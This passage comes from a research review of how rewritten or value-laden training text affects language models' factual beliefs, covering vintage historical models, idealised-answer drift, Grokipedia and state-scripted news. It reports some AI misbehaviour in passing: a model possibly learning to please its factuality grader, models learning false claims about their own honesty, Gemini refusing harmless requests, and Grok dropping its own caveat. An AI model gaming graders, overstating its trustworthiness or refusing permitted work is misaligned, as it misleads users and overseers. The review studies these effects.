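For the factuality run, GPT-OSS-120B judged each attempt by comparing it with the human author's continuation, which it had to treat as accurate. This is a sensible way to handle obscure facts, because no judge could check what happened in Marrenfeld without the page. In a trial without the human continuation, GPT-OSS-120B labelled 21 percent of human-written passages as definite hallucinations, while GPT-4o, with the same prompt, labelled 2 percent.

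But if the web page is wrong, the continuation is judged against its error. The factuality judge also checks only for false statements, not for missing facts. A continuation that replaced the number of families with a remark about kindness could get a full factuality score because it would contain nothing false. A separate quality reward might discourage this, though it mainly rewards coherence.

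GPT-OSS-120B also graded much of the final factuality test, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that this grader scores highly. That can't explain the whole gain, because the share of correct answers also rose from 22.4 to 27.7 percent on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge.

### What added documents teach a model to believe

Adding documents leaves the existing pages unchanged, but a model may learn the added claims as facts. Tice and colleagues measured a fall in misaligned choices, which can't show whether their models also learned the invented news articles in the training text as fact. To find out, a tester would have to ask the models directly about the reported events and how confident they are in their answers.

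The fictional stories in *Teaching Claude Why* carry less of this risk, since a model has presumably seen enough fiction to recognise it. Documents about a model's principles are more ambiguous. "This assistant never deceives its users" reads as a description, but before training it is only a hope. If training fails to make it true, the model has learned something false about itself and might repeat it to a user who asks whether the model can be trusted.

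Of the added-document studies, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closest to measuring belief separately from behaviour. Its model had largely stopped following the shipping charter but could still describe it. The charter belonged to an invented world, so the model could have learned its contents only from the added documents, and it could have done so whether or not those documents were true.

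*Alignment midtraining for animals* is about compassion for animals, which raises a further difficulty because it is closely tied to unsettled science. How much a fish or an insect can suffer is a factual question, and the evidence is much weaker for some species than for others. A writer who wants to encourage compassion has a reason to overstate how certain the answer is. A model that learned this overconfidence would probably score higher on a test of compassion alone, so a developer would also need to check its calibration on questions about animal minds.

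### False claims with a label beside them

Reflections could be useful for pages that contain falsehoods. The developer could leave the false claim in place and have the persona say that it is false, but the model might still believe the claim.

Suppose a hundred pages say that copper roofs repel lightning, and ninety of them carry a reflection that rejects the claim. In Minder and colleagues' method, the words of the page never depend on the reflection, so all hundred pages train the model to continue "copper roofs" with "repel lightning," just as they would without reflections. The reflections train the model to reject the claim about 90 percent of the time when the claim has just appeared and the persona is speaking.

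A user who asks "What kind of roof is safest in a storm?" hasn't mentioned the claim, and the training text doesn't directly determine what the assistant should say. The assistant might draw on the pages and recommend copper, or on the reflections and warn against it. A fair test would therefore need at least three parts: having the model continue an ordinary document, asking the assistant about the claim by name, and asking a question to which the false claim would be the natural answer.

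If a rewriter puts the label first, as in "It is a myth that copper roofs repel lightning," the model learns to predict the false words after "It is a myth that" rather than on their own. But the correction then depends heavily on a few words at the start of the sentence. If the model learns the link between copper roofs and lightning better than it learns the warning, it could repeat the myth.

Minder and colleagues prepared an experiment on this question by adding 60,000 test documents to their corpus, about 0.01 percent of the mix. Some of these describe fictional sciences, and varying shares of them carry reflections, so that a tester could measure how the reflections affect what the model believes. About 10 percent of the ordinary reflections also mention a fact about the persona, such as its name, which would have shown how well a model learns facts from the reflections themselves.

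They ran neither test for the paper. The released training data still includes the test documents and a full list of the conditions, and the trained models are public, so other researchers could run the fictional-science test without pretraining new models.

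## Do trained models judge the past by the present, or report the ideal as the actual?

Researchers have tested finished models for both faults, mostly for reasons unrelated to rewriting. A distorted answer can come from the pretraining text, the post-training or the wording of the question, and few of these tests can separate all three causes.

### Models trained only on old text

An ordinary language model learns about 1913 and the First World War from the same corpus, so hindsight can affect its account of what people expected in 1913. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. They compare the model to a historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 and can't forget the war that followed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) adds that telling a modern model to respect an earlier cutoff is especially unreliable when later events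 bear on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model playing an investor in 1913 might avoid Russian railway bonds without mentioning the revolution that made them worthless.

Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on text from before a chosen year. Göttlich and colleagues at the University of Zurich built the Ranke-4B family, named after the historian Leopold von Ranke, who wanted to show the past as it actually was. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the Zurich models were trained on 80 billion tokens and have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913, nearly 98 percent of them from one large collection of library books. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) built a larger model, talkie, which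 has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, they call such models "vintage".

Later knowledge still gets in, because scanned books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he signed. It can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

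Levine and colleagues had a further problem, closely related to rewriting, when they transcribed scanned pages. Modern AI transcription systems were more accurate than older software but sometimes inserted modern facts into the historical text. Older software doesn't do this, but it garbles so many words that a model trained on its output learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70 percent. Transcription is a much narrower task than turning a page into a moral lesson, so a model that rewrites pages has many more chances to add something from its own training.

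### Keeping modern judgements out of post-training

A vintage model needs post-training before it can hold a conversation, but ordinary post-training data would teach it to answer like a present-day assistant. Levine and colleagues first trained the vintage model talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the preferred ones, which raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

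Talkie's developers acknowledge that feedback from a modern model, Claude, makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version wrote in listicles. Although Claude rated how well the model followed instructions, its preferences may have affected moral tone as well as format. So if talkie condemns something that most writers of the 1920s accepted, the cause could be post-training, later text that leaked into the corpus, or one of the many dissenters whose work is in it.

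Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Every word and number in a training answer had to appear in the historical passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". A program discarded any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote questions to go with the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from later periods. Luo and colleagues then trained their own pre-1913 model to write questions, producing another 287,860 question-answer pairs.

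This rule keeps out a word like "genocide", which nobody used before the 1940s, but it doesn't control which parts of a passage go into the answer. If a passage includes an argument for child labour and an argument against it, an answer that uses only the second would still follow the rule. A language model also helped choose which pairs to keep, and could have favoured answers that suit modern readers.

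The Zurich team aims for post-training that interferes as little as possible with the moral judgements a model acquired in pretraining. SourcePulse's *history-llms*, a summary of the project, calls this "uncontaminated bootstrapping".

### Whether vintage models reproduce past opinion

The natural comparison is between a vintage model and a modern one built in the same way. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computing. They compared the two models on language, numeracy and knowledge, but not on attitudes. Talkie scored lower on knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

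Luo and colleagues measured the probability their models gave to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Vintage models gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoff, while the modern Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities varied little across the three centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoffs limited what the models learned about events, but it doesn't show whether the moral views in their output belong to the period.

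Göttlich and colleagues claim that their models "more reliably reproduce period-specific beliefs, uncertainties, and normative judgments", but the article gives no figures to support this. The claim is plausible, since a model can hardly learn the moral vocabulary of the 1990s from text that stops in 1913.

An answer that sounds true to its period may still misstate what most people thought. Göttlich and colleagues report a warning from Ahmad, a contributor to their workshop, that these models depend on which archives survived, which were digitised, and which languages dominate them. An English corpus from before 1931 must contain far more writing by British officials in India than by the rebels of 1857, whose anger at British racism Satia cited against Sweet. A model trained on it could easily present the officials' views as those of the age.

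Public opinion is also a spread of views, and post-trained models are bad at reproducing one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites earlier studies that used models in place of survey respondents and found that the simulated answers varied less than real people's and leaned towards the views of particular groups. The paper's own experiments suggest that post-trained models can often state the right spread of answers when asked for it, but don't produce that spread when asked for one answer at a time. The paper attributes this failure to post-training.

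A historian who asks a model to role-play a hundred different Victorians may therefore get nearly the same character each time. Asking the model what share of Victorians held each view would probably work better, though the answer would still depend on the training text.

### Gemini's pictures of the past

In February 2024, Google withdrew the Gemini app's feature for making images of people three weeks after launching it. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users were angry about images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and about Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were completely unacceptable.

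Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of ethnicities when people asked for a picture of football players or of someone walking a dog. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time, the feature also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

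When a user asks for an image of someone walking a dog, no fact determines the person's ethnicity, so Google could reasonably choose it based on its wish to represent its users. A request for a German soldier in 1943 is partly a question about history, but the same preference replaced evidence about what such soldiers looked like.

The result was an odd kind of presentism, since the images didn't condemn anyone. A value that Google added to make its product fairer made an army that fought for a racist regime look as though it recruited people of every race. This flattered the Nazis and hid part of what a lesson about Nazism would need to explain.

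Google says the cause was tuning of the finished product, so the case isn't evidence about pretraining text. The feature ran on a separate image model called Imagen 2, and Raghavan doesn't specify whether the tuning changed that model or the instructions it received. But the case shows how a value meant for everyday requests can carry over to historical ones unless somebody tests for it. The moral messages in a rewritten corpus could affect answers about history in the same way, and they would be harder to remove.

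### When an ordinary question gets an idealised answer

Television gives a simple example of reporting the ideal as the actual. People watch more hours on average than most would consider ideal. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average and the ideal number of hours in separate conversations. In a third conversation they asked, "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" They call the answer the sample.

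They did this for 500 subjects in ten domains and averaged ten answers to each question. The questions failed for 10 subjects, and GPT-4 gave the same average and ideal for another 46. Of the remaining 444 samples, 304, or 68 percent, fell on the ideal side of the average. If samples were equally likely to fall on either side, a result this lopsided would almost never occur.

To measure how far a sample moves, Sivaprasad and colleagues use

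drift = (A − S) × sign(A − I) / |A − I|

where A is the average the model reports, I is its ideal and S is its sample. The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. The drift is 0 when the sample equals the average and 1 when it equals the ideal. In one run GPT-4 gave an average of 3.36 hours of television, an ideal of 1.85 and a sample of 3.25. The drift was 0.11/1.51, or about 0.07, so the sample had moved 7 percent of the way to the ideal.

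GPT-4 could state the average when the question contained the word "average". Its answers drifted toward the ideal only when the question was worded more loosely, as most people would word it. A model can therefore pass a test of factual knowledge and still give slightly idealised answers in conversation.

Sivaprasad and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a doctor and estimate how many weeks a patient would take to recover. In 26 of 35 cases, the estimate deviated from the average toward the ideal. The ideal was usually shorter than the average, so a hospital that relied on these estimates might discharge patients too early.

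They also ran an experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", to check that the ideal causes the shift. GPT-4 received a list of 100 people's weekly hours, averaging about 45, with a grade beside each number, and had to pick a sample number of hours. The samples averaged 46.7 when the longest hours had the best grades, 36.5 when the shortest did, and 44.95 when the grades favoured the middle. The averages GPT-4 reported stayed close to 45 throughout.

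Only the grades changed, so they must have shifted the samples, though much further down than up. But the grades were in the prompt, so the experiment shows that an ideal there can shift the model's answer, but not whether ideals in the pretraining text do the same. GPT-4 might also have treated the grades as a hint about which number to pick, since they had no other obvious purpose.

### Where the drift might come from

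The ideals for the 500 real subjects must come from training. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested five Llama models before and after post-training, and the results help show which stage of training is responsible.

| Model | Samples on the ideal side, pretraining only | Samples on the ideal side, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.9 percent | 60.7 percent |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61.3 percent | 64.2 percent |
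| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62.2 percent | 68.8 percent |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 60.8 percent | 71.6 percent |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 72.6 percent | 77.7 percent |

Post-training raised the figure every time, but all the pretrained models except the smallest were already clearly above 50 percent. This suggests that much of the effect begins in pretraining, although Sivaprasad and colleagues say they haven't established where the ideals come from. Ordinary web text could be enough to produce the effect, since pages about sleep, for instance, probably give the recommended number of hours more often than the number people actually get. A developer who rewrites pages to promote good behaviour would add to that imbalance.

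People show the same drift. Sivaprasad and colleagues based their method on a 2020 psychology experiment by Adam Bear and colleagues, in which 1,200 people saw a hundred amounts of an invented activity, each with a health grade. When asked for the first amount that came to mind, people gave numbers that leaned towards whichever end had the better grades. They also did this with familiar subjects such as television, for which they gave an average of 3.38 hours, an ideal of 1.63 and a sample of 2.87. That is a drift of 0.29, about four times GPT-4's. If people also write this way, a model could learn the same drift from text that nobody has rewritten.

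Some of the apparent drift may not be distortion. Suppose nine drivers get one parking ticket a year and a tenth gets eleven. The average is two and the ideal is zero, so nine of the ten drivers are closer to the ideal than the average is. A model that accurately described a typical driver would therefore seem to drift towards the ideal. The same applies to lying, drinking or anything else that a few people do far more than the rest. This skew can't explain the glubbing result, because those numbers were spread evenly around their average.

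Some of the samples are implausible. Sivaprasad and colleagues reran 36 of the subjects from the human study on GPT-4, and 32 of the printed samples fall between 2 and 6, whatever the unit. The sample for daily calories is 3.7, against an average of 2,400 and an ideal of 2,000. For dollars cheated on taxes it is 2.88, against an average of 508. A sample of 3.7 calories is not a credible idealised estimate, but it counts as drift because it is below the average, as the ideal is. The cause may be a processing error confined to this rerun. But the main count of 304 also depends only on which side of the average a sample falls, so similarly implausible samples could have inflated it.

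The failure described in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* might produce odd samples like these even if values had no influence. But it comes from post-training, so it wouldn't account for the drift in models with only pretraining. It also wouldn't explain why the glubbing samples followed the grades.

*Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling*, a small, informal rerun with GPT-4o mini in May 2026, got mixed results. Only 11 of 25 samples moved from the model's stated average towards the ideal. The sample for sleep moved towards the ideal, the one for sugary drinks moved away from it, and several matched the average exactly. The rerun also compared answers on 24 subjects with outside figures. The sample was closer to the outside figure than the stated average was in 10 cases and further from it in 8, so a shift away from the stated average isn't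 necessarily an error.

The two studies' results also differ on whether instructions help. In the rerun, the drift nearly vanished when GPT-4o mini was told to ignore the grades in a version of the glubbing task. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that GPT-4 still drifted when explicitly told not to. Neither model is current, and the rerun used far fewer subjects, so the size of the effect in today's models is uncertain.

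### Labelling a fact and judging a violation

Ideals can affect how people report facts, and those reports can affect a model's verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Judging facts, judging norms* with four invented rulebooks: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each rulebook prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

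The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rulebook and had 20 people label each one in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each of three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person ticked any of them. In the judgement condition, people saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

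The factual condition produced more violations, although the two methods should logically agree, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions differed significantly for 3.5 percent of individual comments and 37.8 percent of individual meals, including 63 percent of the meals that people found hard to classify.

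Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. People in the factual condition might have lacked context, so the researchers told another group the purpose of the labels, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but a gap remained. Asking about the violation after the features instead of before them made no significant difference, and neither did asking whether an item complied with the rule.

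They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. This is inductive risk again. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the threshold for reporting a violation rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Someone who is 60 percent sure that a skirt counts as short would then tick "short" on a factual form but wouldn't report a breach of the dress code, even though their belief about the skirt is the same in both cases.

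The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against human judgements of violation. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching to judgement labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent for switching to a larger model.

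This study gives the strongest causal evidence of those covered here, because its paired classifiers differed only in their labels. But the classifiers were small, and the labellers all came from one platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The results are relevant to SafeLM's scoring prompt, which gives a page a high score for briefly mentioning a weapon or a crime, though they don't show how a chat model would behave. People asked directly whether such pages were harmful might well have flagged fewer of them.

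For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to say the feature was present when they were judging a violation. A moral question can therefore change the factual answers people give alongside it, and text that always combines facts with verdicts may be distorted in the same way.

### Asking about a practice twice

A test of rewriting could use this separation by asking two questions about the same practice, one about fact, such as "What did most people in 1850 think of child labour?", and one about morality, such as "Was child labour in 1850 wrong?" The tester would score the factual answer against historical evidence. The moral question has no answer key, so the tester would record only how often the model condemns the practice.

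This avoids penalising a developer for successfully teaching values. A model can condemn child labour and still correctly report that many people in 1850 accepted it. If it instead claims that most people in 1850 also condemned child labour, it has attributed a present-day view to the past.

Testing whether rewriting caused the error requires models that differ only in their pretraining text. One would train on the original pages, a second on neutral rewrites of them, and a third on value-carrying rewrites of the same length by the same rewriter. The neutral rewrites matter because rewriters add praise and drop hedges even without a moral prompt. A fourth model could train on the original pages with reflections inserted.

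Suppose 70 percent of a country's adults approved of caning schoolchildren in a 1955 poll, and 15 percent approve today. The drift formula works here too, with the 1955 figure replacing the average and today's figure replacing the ideal. The results might look like this.

| Pretraining text | Model's estimate of approval in 1955 | Drift towards today's figure | Answers that condemn caning |
|---|---|---|---|
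| Original pages | 66 percent | 0.07 | 60 percent |
| Neutral rewrites | 64 percent | 0.11 | 61 percent |
| Value-carrying rewrites | 52 percent | 0.33 | 90 percent |

In these invented results, the developer wanted the rise in condemnation from 61 to 90 percent. The fall in the estimate from 64 to 52 percent is a factual distortion, because the poll hasn't changed. If the estimate had stayed at 64 percent, the model would have learned the value without distorting this fact.

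The test would need to cover many subjects, because results on a single one could mislead. It would also need to include some on which people in the past were closer to present-day views than readers tend to assume. Otherwise a model could do well by always answering that people used to be crueller. The twentieth century is easier to score because there are opinion polls, whereas for 1850 historians would have to agree on answers from sources such as petitions, votes and sermons.

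A model might also give a poor estimate because the rewriter removed the relevant facts. A tester could check this by asking about morally neutral details from the same pages, such as the year a law passed. If value-carrying rewrites make those answers worse too, the model has probably lost knowledge in general. If the neutral answers stay accurate while its estimates of past opinion move towards present opinion, the values are the likelier cause.

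The two questions should go in separate conversations, since Barron and colleagues found that asking people about their values first moved their factual answers towards those of their own camp. A loosely worded factual question, such as "How did people feel about caning in 1955?", would detect a shift in answers that disappears when the question asks for a percentage.

The tester should run every test before post-training and again after giving the models identical post-training. In the first round, each model can complete a sentence such as "In 1955, the share of adults who approved of caning was". If the gap between the models already exists then, the pretraining text caused it. If it appears only afterwards, the rewrites may have changed how the model responds to post-training. Each version would also need several training runs with different random seeds, to rule out chance.

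Researchers could run the same test on Levine and colleagues' talkie and its modern twin without any new pretraining. But the twin's training text reflects both what people have learned since 1930 and how their morals have changed, so if the two models' results differed, researchers couldn't tell whether the knowledge or the morals had caused the difference.

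## An encyclopedia rewritten by a model, and state media in training data

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced a far larger rewriting project than any researchers have tested. He said his company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which makes the language model Grok, would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and then retrain Grok on the result. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, dates the post to 20 June and quotes his reason, that any model trained on uncorrected data contains "far too much garbage". Musk also invited users to send in "divisive facts" for Grok's training, which Business Today (2025) explains as statements that are politically incorrect but, in his view, true.

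Musk presented the plan as a way to correct errors, not to teach values, but he also called for politically incorrect truths, which means choosing facts for their politics as well as their accuracy. Such selection can distort an account even when every sentence in it is true, as Butterfield argued about whig historians.

### What xAI announced and what it released

According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Musk said on a podcast in September 2025 that Grok identifies what is true, partly true, false or missing on a page, then rewrites the page accordingly. He used Wikipedia as his example but said the same applied to books, PDFs and websites. This method aims to correct the source rather than reproduce it faithfully. If it works, the rewrite contradicts the source wherever the source is wrong, and a key-point test would count each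 correction as a fault.

These statements describe a plan and don't establish that xAI rewrote a whole corpus or trained any version of Grok on a rewritten one. Business Today describes Grok 3 as trained on synthetic data, but xAI released that model four months before Musk's post, and synthetic data doesn't have to consist of rewritten pages.

A change in Grok's answers wouldn't settle the matter either, because xAI can change them without retraining. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an xAI employee altered Grok's standing instructions to make it ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change and said nobody had authorised it.

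xAI did release Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. It had about 885,000 articles at launch and more than 6 million by August 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. Readers can suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to accept them. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, after which the public log showed many accepted edits as rejected. They found no changes to any article after 24 April. IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported on 1 October that editing had resumed and that version 0.3 was out.

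Grokipedia's text already reaches people through other AI systems. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia and roughly 25 million of Wikipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and similar products. Developers who train models on web crawls may also train on Grokipedia's articles, whether or not xAI uses them to train Grok.

### Which articles Grok rewrote

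Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 of the launch articles with Wikipedia's versions. About 56 percent of the articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Their embedding similarity to the Wikipedia versions averaged 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the rest. Triedman is a part-time contractor at Wikimedia Enterprise but carried out the study independently.

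Some articles without the notice also copied parts of Wikipedia word for word. The one on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India kept Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996", so Grok had not corrected every page it took over.

Grok made its largest changes to articles on topics where values matter most. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 93 percent of 2,056 articles on topics Wikipedia classes as controversial lacked the notice. The average similarity of these articles was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. In a random sample, most articles on biology, computing and sport carried the notice, while most on history, politics, war and religion did not. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, found that Grok was also more likely to rewrite pages with many references and pages whose editors had recently undone each other's changes.

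Grokipedia articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources, but the mix of sources is different.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7 percent | 7.7 percent |
| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9 percent | 5.4 percent |
| Articles that cite a source on their blacklist | 0.6 percent | 5.5 percent |
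| Citations to sites that outside raters scored 0.6 or higher out of 1 | 27.4 percent | 21.3 percent |

The first three rows depend on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk disputes. The last row combines independent ratings and shows a similar pattern. Neither list covers most of the sources the two encyclopedias cite. Grok used more scholarship by one measure, since 19 of its 100 most-cited sites are academic, compared with 2 of Wikipedia's.

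Grok also cited itself. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok that users of the social network X had shared. In one, a user asked Grok for damaging information about Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. Grok ended its answer by calling the material "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia's article used this answer as its source for the claim that the aftermath of a 1999 food contamination scandal had damaged trust in Belgian institutions, but left out the warning. The claim may well be solid, but a reader of the article can't tell that Grok had called some of the material speculative.

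### Errors and misplaced doubt

The rewritten encyclopedia was meant to remove falsehoods, but none of the large comparisons tested whether it has fewer of them than its source. Hadad and colleagues state that they did not evaluate accuracy, and Triedman and Mantzarlis leave checking claims to future work. The evidence about errors therefore comes from individual articles.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an error in Grokipedia's original entry about her. The entry claimed that her team at the Stanford Internet Observatory had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, which she says is false. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026), the journalist Bill Adair criticises Grokipedia's accuracy but argues that Wikipedia could learn from its ability to find obscure details. Triedman and Mantzarlis likewise preferred Grok's article on the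 Canadian actress Ellen David to Wikipedia's, which listed her films in one long sentence.

Grok sometimes added doubt, whereas most of the rewriters discussed so far removed it. DiResta complains that Grokipedia made it unclear that vaccines don't cause autism, because it gave prominence to people whose papers journals had retracted. A reader would be left less certain than the evidence warrants, and a model trained on many such pages could become underconfident about settled science.

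*Elon Musk challenges Wikipedia with his own AI encyclopedia* (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 2025) gives another example, in which an error is harder to find. Grokipedia described the evidence for medical treatment of transgender people as "limited and of low quality", while Wikipedia's page said that scientific understanding of the subject had existed for decades. The encyclopedias differ here in what they include, but both statements could be true, since the first is about the strength of the evidence for treatment and the second is about how long the field has existed.

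### Slant in both encyclopedias

Musk has called Wikipedia an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and earlier research gives his complaint some support. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a study that found bias in many of Wikipedia's articles on American politics, though the direction changed over time. It also cites a 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found a mild to moderate tendency to write about public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. Other critics point out that most of Wikipedia's editors come from a few social groups. But a study cited in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) found less bias in articles with more revisions, which suggests that editors correct one another.

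Vlahos and colleagues compared 1,394 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles about members of governments around the world. Four language models (Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. They rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased in either direction, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly more biased than Wikipedia, with average distances from neutral of 0.42 and 0.38.

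They then compared the ratings with experts' scores for the politicians' parties. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians on the economic right and less favourable to supporters of gay rights. Wikipedia was more favourable to supporters of gay rights and, to a lesser extent, of immigration. Party ideology explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings but 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

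These results depend on the judgement of language models, most of which lean left of centre in other tests. Grok's rating of its own work makes this lean a less likely explanation for the overall gap, though Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare any of the ratings with human ratings. They also defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does. When they removed the definition and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs, 86 percent didn't change.

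Koch and Posztos found a different pattern in the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a classifier that estimates, for each sentence, the probabilities that the author supports conservatives or liberals, and they defined an article's lean as the difference between the two. In their February 2026 sample, nine in ten Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while the average lean of Democratic biographies was nearly the same on both.

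Much of this depended on how conservative or liberal the politician was. Koch and Posztos took scores for 1,022 politicians from their votes in Congress, where negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. The average difference between the two encyclopedias follows the line

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × score

On Grokipedia, the biography of a conservative who scores 0.5 leans 0.18 further right, while that of a liberal who scores −0.5 leans about 0.05 further left. Grok therefore seems to exaggerate each politician's position and also shift biographies to the right. Koch and Posztos suggest that it may write about politicians in the voice of their supporters. Biographies of Republicans showed no significant extra shift if Musk's political action committee had spent money on their races.

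The classifier can't distinguish taking sides from describing someone who does. Wikipedia reports neutrally that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate" and that the law applies from around six weeks of pregnancy. The description of DeWine fits his record, but "pro-life" is the term that opponents of abortion use for themselves, so it also implies a judgment. The detail about six weeks is useful.

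Hadad and colleagues measured tone in the opening sections of 374 articles on American politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. The two encyclopedias usually had a similar tone, but Grokipedia gave more praise and focused less on controversy in articles about figures such as Donald Trump and Marco Rubio. Hadad and colleagues also describe Grokipedia's language as more "moralized" in their introduction, but they measured praise and conflict rather than moral judgement, so their results don't support this.

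All these studies compare two texts, and none trained a model on either. To learn how Grok's rewriting would affect a model's beliefs, researchers would need to train matched models, one on each set of articles. Comparing successive versions of Grok can't isolate this effect, because xAI changes much more than the training text from one version to the next.

### What state-scripted news does to a model

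Governments wrote value-laden reference works long before language models existed. Prospect gives the example of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, published from 1926 to show the superiority of socialist culture. A successor later supplied material for Ruwiki, a pro-Russian version of Wikipedia. Governments also script the news, which lets researchers study what happens when a model learns from such text.

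Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 198,872 more from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

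Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the scripted text in the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) instead reports filtering Russian web text by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. In a language with little text, filtering can remove a substantial share of the data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media made up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

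Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They trained one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web pages. All three then received the same post-training in English. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The other two datasets had smaller effects in the same direction.

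The researchers print the models' answers to one question, whether China is an autocracy.

| Extra pretraining text (64,000 documents) | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power. |
| General web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads its government. |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, it has a hybrid political system. |
| Government-scripted news | No, it is a democratic country. |

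The word "autocracy" both describes a government and judges it, so part of the disagreement is about values. But how a country chooses its rulers is a matter of fact. The model trained on scripted news said China's system fully reflects "people's democracy", which is the government's own description. That comes close to presenting an official ideal as fact, though it is only one answer, chosen as an illustration.

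This experiment comes closer to testing the effects of value-laden training text than any audit of Grokipedia does, because it changed what a model learned and then measured its answers. The comparison with unscripted news also helps rule out subject matter as the cause.

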